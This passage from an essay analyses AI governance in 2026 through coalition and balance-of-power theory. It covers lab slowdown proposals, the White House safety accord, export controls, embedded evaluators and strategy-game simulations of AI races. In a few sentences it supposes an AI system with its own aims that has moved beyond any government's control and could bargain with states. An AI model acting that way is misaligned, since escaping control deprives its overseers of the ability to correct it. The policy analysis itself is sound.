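- **12 September:** Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls for slower development. Sam Altman of OpenAI agrees within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI back the general direction.
- **29 September:** Six firms sign a voluntary accord at the White House.
- **30 November:** Amodei outlines a law. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders propose shared limits on how capable AI may become, and Hassabis endorses the British prime minister's call for a global pact.

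More than 1,200 people had signed the July letter by the next day, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and Willison (2026) soon afterwards put the number at 1,324. The signers described a collective-action problem in which every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration" (reprinted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked for tools for slowing down rather than for a slowdown, which probably made the letter easier to sign. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signers do not agree with one another.

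Anthropic's conduct gives a rough idea of how much competition matters. In November, Amodei proposed legal "speed limits" that would make a firm wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). According to a newsletter post on the proposals (Parekh, *AI*, 2026), Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Its own wait is roughly a sixth to a quarter of the one it wants for everyone. Olson and Zeckhauser would expect this of a large ally, which contributes something alone but less than would be best for the group. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because Amodei calls these measures first steps and may mean to lengthen the wait.

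This is hard to call balancing. If the threat is another firm, a joint slowdown is closer to arms control than to an alliance. If the threat is the AI systems themselves, every member of the coalition is also building them. The nearest Indian parallel is a ruler who feared the Company but paid for its troops.

The relative-gains explanation can be tested more clearly. In September, Amodei promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A firm that was behind and cared mainly about its position relative to rivals should have refused to preserve a rival's lead. OpenAI agreed even though Anthropic was winning the race, as Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). This is only weak evidence against relative gains as the main obstacle, because agreeing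 in public committed OpenAI to nothing. The November proposals were received coldly outside Anthropic, according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026).

Firms and officials have also passed responsibility to each other. The firms' employees asked the government for help in July. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the firms to work together. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, told the firms to slow down on their own if they wanted to. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks wanted the firms to be disciplined by product liability rather than by a system of official approvals.

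This resembles buck-passing, but a buck-passer believes the threat is real. Sacks, by contrast, said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic", in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Schweller's account of underbalancing, in which leaders disagree about whether there is a danger, fits American politics better.

The White House accord reflects that disagreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection: internal controls on the most capable models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The firms also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it added no legal requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the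 terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A firm could sign to restrain its rivals or just to please the president, so we can infer little about motive from the signatures.

A dispute over military contracts looks more like the Company's separate deals. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Nearly a thousand of their employees signed a letter declaring "We Will Not Be Divided". In Cason and Mui's game, the Pentagon would be the leader, Anthropic the victim and the other two firms the possible beneficiaries. The employees objected on Anthropic's behalf, as some beneficiaries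 did for victims in the laboratory, but they did not control their firms' decisions.

### Rival states

Amodei opposes a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". His plan would have the United States seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips. Grieco's formula shows how these two aims could be compatible. Suppose a joint slowdown would bring the United States a gain of 3 and China a gain of 5, because China could use the time to catch up. If the American k towards China is 2, the deal is worth 3 − 2 × (5 − 3) = −1 to the United States, so it would refuse. If export controls hold China's gain down to 4, the deal is worth 3 − 2 × (4 − 3) = 1, and the United States would accept. China would also have to accept a slowdown that left the controls in place.

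Powell's argument about relative gains suggests that fear of attack could produce the same policy. Amodei objects specifically to authoritarian states, which sounds more like Walt's concern with intentions than a general dislike of falling behind. American interests are also divided. In a second *AI* post, Parekh (2026) says that Amodei and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, have been on opposite sides over China all year. Nvidia would gain from selling more chips there, so the United States is not a single bargainer, just as the Marathas were not in 1803.

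Within the United States, the government has dealt with new models mostly by informal arrangement. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, without requiring a licence. The government then used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models for almost three weeks, and OpenAI held back the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. The firms were obeying a government with legal power over them, so their compliance was not really bandwagoning. Unlike the Indian rulers, American firms are under an authority that could enforce an agreement between them, so their collective-action problem is easier to solve if that authority wants to solve it.

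Middle powers have mostly acted separately. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) describes India's roughly $1.14 billion programme for computing power and Indian-language models, Saudi Arabia's state-backed firm HUMAIN, and the United Arab Emirates' partnership with Microsoft and the firm Core42. Building one's own capacity is a mild form of balancing, but building it with Microsoft is closer to bandwagoning, or at least to hedging, because it reduces one kind of dependence on American firms and adds another.

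Singh and Sengupta's model gives a reason to pool resources, although they apply it only to one country or region at a time. They rate a country's data, D, and computing power, C, from 0 to 1. The country's control over its own AI models rises with its spending on them and by a further θDC, where θ measures how much data and computing power reinforce each other. Suppose θ is .5, one country has D = .9 and C = .2, and another has D = .2 and C = .9. Alone, each gains .5 × .18 = .09 from this term. If they shared everything, each would have .9 of both and gain .5 × .81, or about .41. But each would then depend on the other, and the country with the computing power might get a better offer from an American firm.

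The proposal closest to joint action came from the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, who called for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. The pact would include the leading powers as well as those trying to catch up with them. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers around the world had mixed reactions to Amodei's September call.

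### Publics and elections

The public can act through petitions, votes or its choice of products. More than 50,000 people signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely and strong public support for doing so. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* notes that the signers included prominent people from the left and the right. A petition does not show what share of the public agrees, because people choose whether to sign. A good opinion poll could measure that share, but answering a poll requires no sacrifice, so even a large majority for limits would not show that people would give up a useful service to get them.

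American voters had a chance to do more in November 2026, when the Democrats won both houses of Congress. The publication Transformer judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But campaign groups that favoured AI safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly, so candidates may have learned that supporting limits on AI is not politically dangerous. Those local votes on AI were the closest the public came to balancing, though for most voters AI was one issue among many.

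Many people who would vote to restrict chatbots presumably also use them. These choices can be consistent, because one person's boycott achieves almost nothing, as in the earlier example of a system with three offers. Using a chatbot therefore does not imply support for the firms.

### What players did in simulated races

Simulations can show how people behave when the AI race is further along. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) report on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024 and lasting almost 200 hours in total. Players acted as governments, such as those of the United States and China, and firms, such as Google, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop AI powerful enough to transform society.

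Players usually split into national blocs, with American firms siding with the United States and Chinese firms with China. When one bloc fell behind, it often used military action to stop the other from deploying its most powerful AI, which is a dangerous form of balancing. Firms tended to stress safety to governments while giving it less priority internally. Theft of AI models or technical secrets was one of the most common events.

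Players found it hard to cooperate and usually did so only when a government imposed it, through nationalisation in China or partnerships between government and firms in the United States. Even when they agreed to slow down, they often deceived each other. Yet good outcomes almost always required coordination. The facilitators came to think that an agreement protecting the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments was critical. Some of what they describe resembles a promise not to treat rivals as the Company treated Awadh.

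These findings come from structured interviews with three senior facilitators about what they remembered, not from a count of moves. The designers built the game around a race, so it cannot be used to estimate how likely a race is. Nobody played an AI system with its own aims that could make offers to the others. The results are more useful as a warning about agreements between rivals. Players still cheated even though they could talk freely and had read the same briefing, whereas communication had helped people resist in the laboratory.

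### Banning separate deals, or publishing them

The most obvious remedy is to forbid coalition members from making separate terms with the opponent. The allies of 1790 adopted such a ban and made peace together, whereas Poona had made a separate peace at Salbai in 1782. But the 1790 alliance was winning, and its strongest member wanted to keep the others' trust, so the ban may have needed little enforcement.

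States today still have no authority above them to punish one that makes a separate deal. Firms do, but the law may also prevent them from coordinating. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination among firms are legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back. If OpenAI and Google had promised not to accept military terms that Anthropic refused, a court might have treated the promise as an illegal boycott. Firms may therefore need an exemption before they can make a binding agreement of this kind.

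Requiring equal treatment could sometimes work better than a ban. Segal's model and Landeo and Spier's experiments suggest that people are harder to divide if everyone must get the same terms, especially when they can talk to one another. A government could impose this rule on an AI firm in its own territory, much as many countries require electricity networks to serve customers on equal terms. It would have no obvious way to impose it on an AI system already beyond its control.

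The evidence is mixed on whether disclosing offers does harm. In the models, a strong party that approaches others one at a time benefits when each can see that its neighbour has given in. In the experiment by Boone and colleagues, sellers excluded their rival somewhat more often when the first offer was public. The timing probably matters. If a firm or government had to publish an offer a month before accepting it, the others would have time to object or make a better one. If they heard about it only afterwards, they might conclude that resistance was over. Neither the models nor the experiments included such a waiting period, so this is only a plausible guess.

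### Penalties and verification

In Che, Huang and Lim's model, a large enough penalty for abandoning a partner makes a defence treaty work even when the partner doubts that it is in danger. A law that applies to every frontier firm could have a similar effect, which is why Amodei thinks only legislation can ensure that all of them comply. The White House accord has no such mechanism.

The penalty needed to deter cheating depends on how likely the cheating is to be detected. Suppose a firm could gain $500 million by secretly skipping a waiting period. If inspectors have a one-in-four chance of catching it, only a fine of more than $2 billion will deter it. If they have a four-in-five chance, a fine of just over $625 million is enough. Governments find it easier to impose the smaller fine, so better inspection also makes the threat of punishment more believable.

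Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to this. They are outside experts with access similar to an employee's, who can check how a firm trains its models as well as test the finished product. Banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. The deception in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' games is a good argument for them, but they would be less useful against separate deals, because an evaluator who can watch every training run may still not hear of a private understanding between the firm's head and a minister.

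States could use export controls as a penalty, denying chips to a country that refused to slow down. But a penalty encourages cooperation only if cooperating avoids it. If the United States intends to keep its controls whether or not China cooperates, they may slow China down but give it no reason to join an agreement. To use them as an incentive, the United States would have to offer to relax them, which a government worried about relative gains would find hard to do.

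### Sharing the gains

Nana Fadnavis let Haidar Ali keep disputed land to bring him into the coalition of 1780, so sharing gains can at least start an alliance. Whether it can hold one together depends on how many members are indispensable, meaning that any one of them could wreck the effort by leaving. In the earlier example of three states, the Company could offer up to 12 to break a front worth 30. Sharing alone would prevent this only if each state stood to lose more than 12 by leaving, so the front would have to be worth more than 36. With five indispensable members, it would have to be worth more than 60. In general, the front must be worth more than the strong party's gain from breaking it multiplied by the number of indispensable members.

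This is an argument for designing limits on AI that can survive a few defections. It also suggests helping the members who would lose most by joining. Sacks objects that requirements such as audits are fixed costs, which large firms can afford and small ones cannot. A government could fund small firms' audits with a levy on large ones. Exempting small firms would be simpler, but VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those people can download and alter.

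### Restraint by the leader

A leading power can also try to reassure its rivals. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them as independent states, which they call "trampling". They want to prevent a rival from starting a war while it still can. They are not sure that AI could give any country such an overwhelming advantage, but they think the fear of it might lead a rival to attack.

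They give two reasons why promises of this kind are hard to believe. First, penalties for breaking a promise deter less as the state that made it grows more powerful. A penalty that would deter the United States today might be trivial once AI had made it far richer and stronger. Second, intentions change, because new people take office or power alters those already there. The Company's record illustrates both. Parliament could recall a governor-general for an unauthorised war, but that was a minor penalty compared with gaining most of the Maratha lands. Cornwallis's caution in 1787 was a poor guide to what Wellesley would do eleven years later.

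Patell and Guest distinguish signals that would be hard to fake from what they call foreclosure guarantees, steps that make trampling difficult or impossible. Governments usually commit themselves through public promises, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Other options include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules developers set for their models, and using hardware that prevents an AI system from having certain capabilities.

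The United States may not need to reassure a rival completely. Suppose the rival would lose 100 if the United States trampled it and 30 if it fought a preventive war. If the United States is certain to gain the power to trample it, the rival will keep the peace only if it thinks the chance that the United States would use that power is below 30 per cent. If the rival thinks the United States has a 60 per cent chance of gaining the power, this threshold rises to 50 per cent. If it thinks the chance of gaining the power is only 25 per cent, it does better to wait even if it is sure the United States would use it. These numbers are invented, but they show why Patell and Guest think restraint is more feasible when rivals are uncertain. The promise of restraint also needs to last only until the rival expects to catch up.

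A leader's restraint can protect weaker states, but it can also weaken their cooperation. In the model by Che and colleagues, anything that gives the leader more to lose by attacking can also persuade bystanders that the next attack will be a special case, so they stop helping one another. Restraint that physically removes the leader's ability to harm weaker states is safer for them than restraint that only makes harm less likely. Removing that ability would also be more useful with an AI system that had its own aims, since such a system would have no voters or allies to hold it to a promise.

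### The case against uniting

A coalition can serve its strongest member. Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established firms would use the rules to keep out competitors. Karpf, who supports regulation, thinks the industry, and especially its leading firm, should not be writing the rules. The Maratha chiefs similarly worried about joining a coalition under Mahadji Sindhia.

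Anthropic's delay to its own training is some evidence against the charge, because a firm interested only in burdening others would not have slowed itself. But the company's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh, so investors do not seem to have thought the delay expensive. One morning's share price proves very little, though. The charge also does not depend on Amodei's motives, since sincere people can write rules that happen to suit them. It supports letting others design the rules more than it supports having no rules.

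Uniting can also delay real benefits. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, makes this point against stopping altogether. If AI research would produce a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year, delaying it by 75 days would mean about 20,000 more deaths, and five such delays in a row would mean about 100,000. A short delay could easily be justified if it substantially reduced the risk of a catastrophe. A ban like the one in the 2025 statement is harder to judge. It has no end date, and lifting it requires both scientific agreement and public support, so a determined minority of scientists might be able to prolong it for decades.

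The most serious objection is that a coalition can bring about the conflict it is meant to prevent. Wellesley moved against the Maratha chiefs partly because he feared they would combine, and in the simulations the bloc that resorted to force was often the one losing the race. If democracies agreed to slow down together while denying chips to China, Beijing might see the agreement as an attempt to secure a permanent lead. Inviting China to join on stated terms would make the agreement less threatening, but the other members would then need a way to check what Chinese laboratories were doing, and China would want to check theirs.
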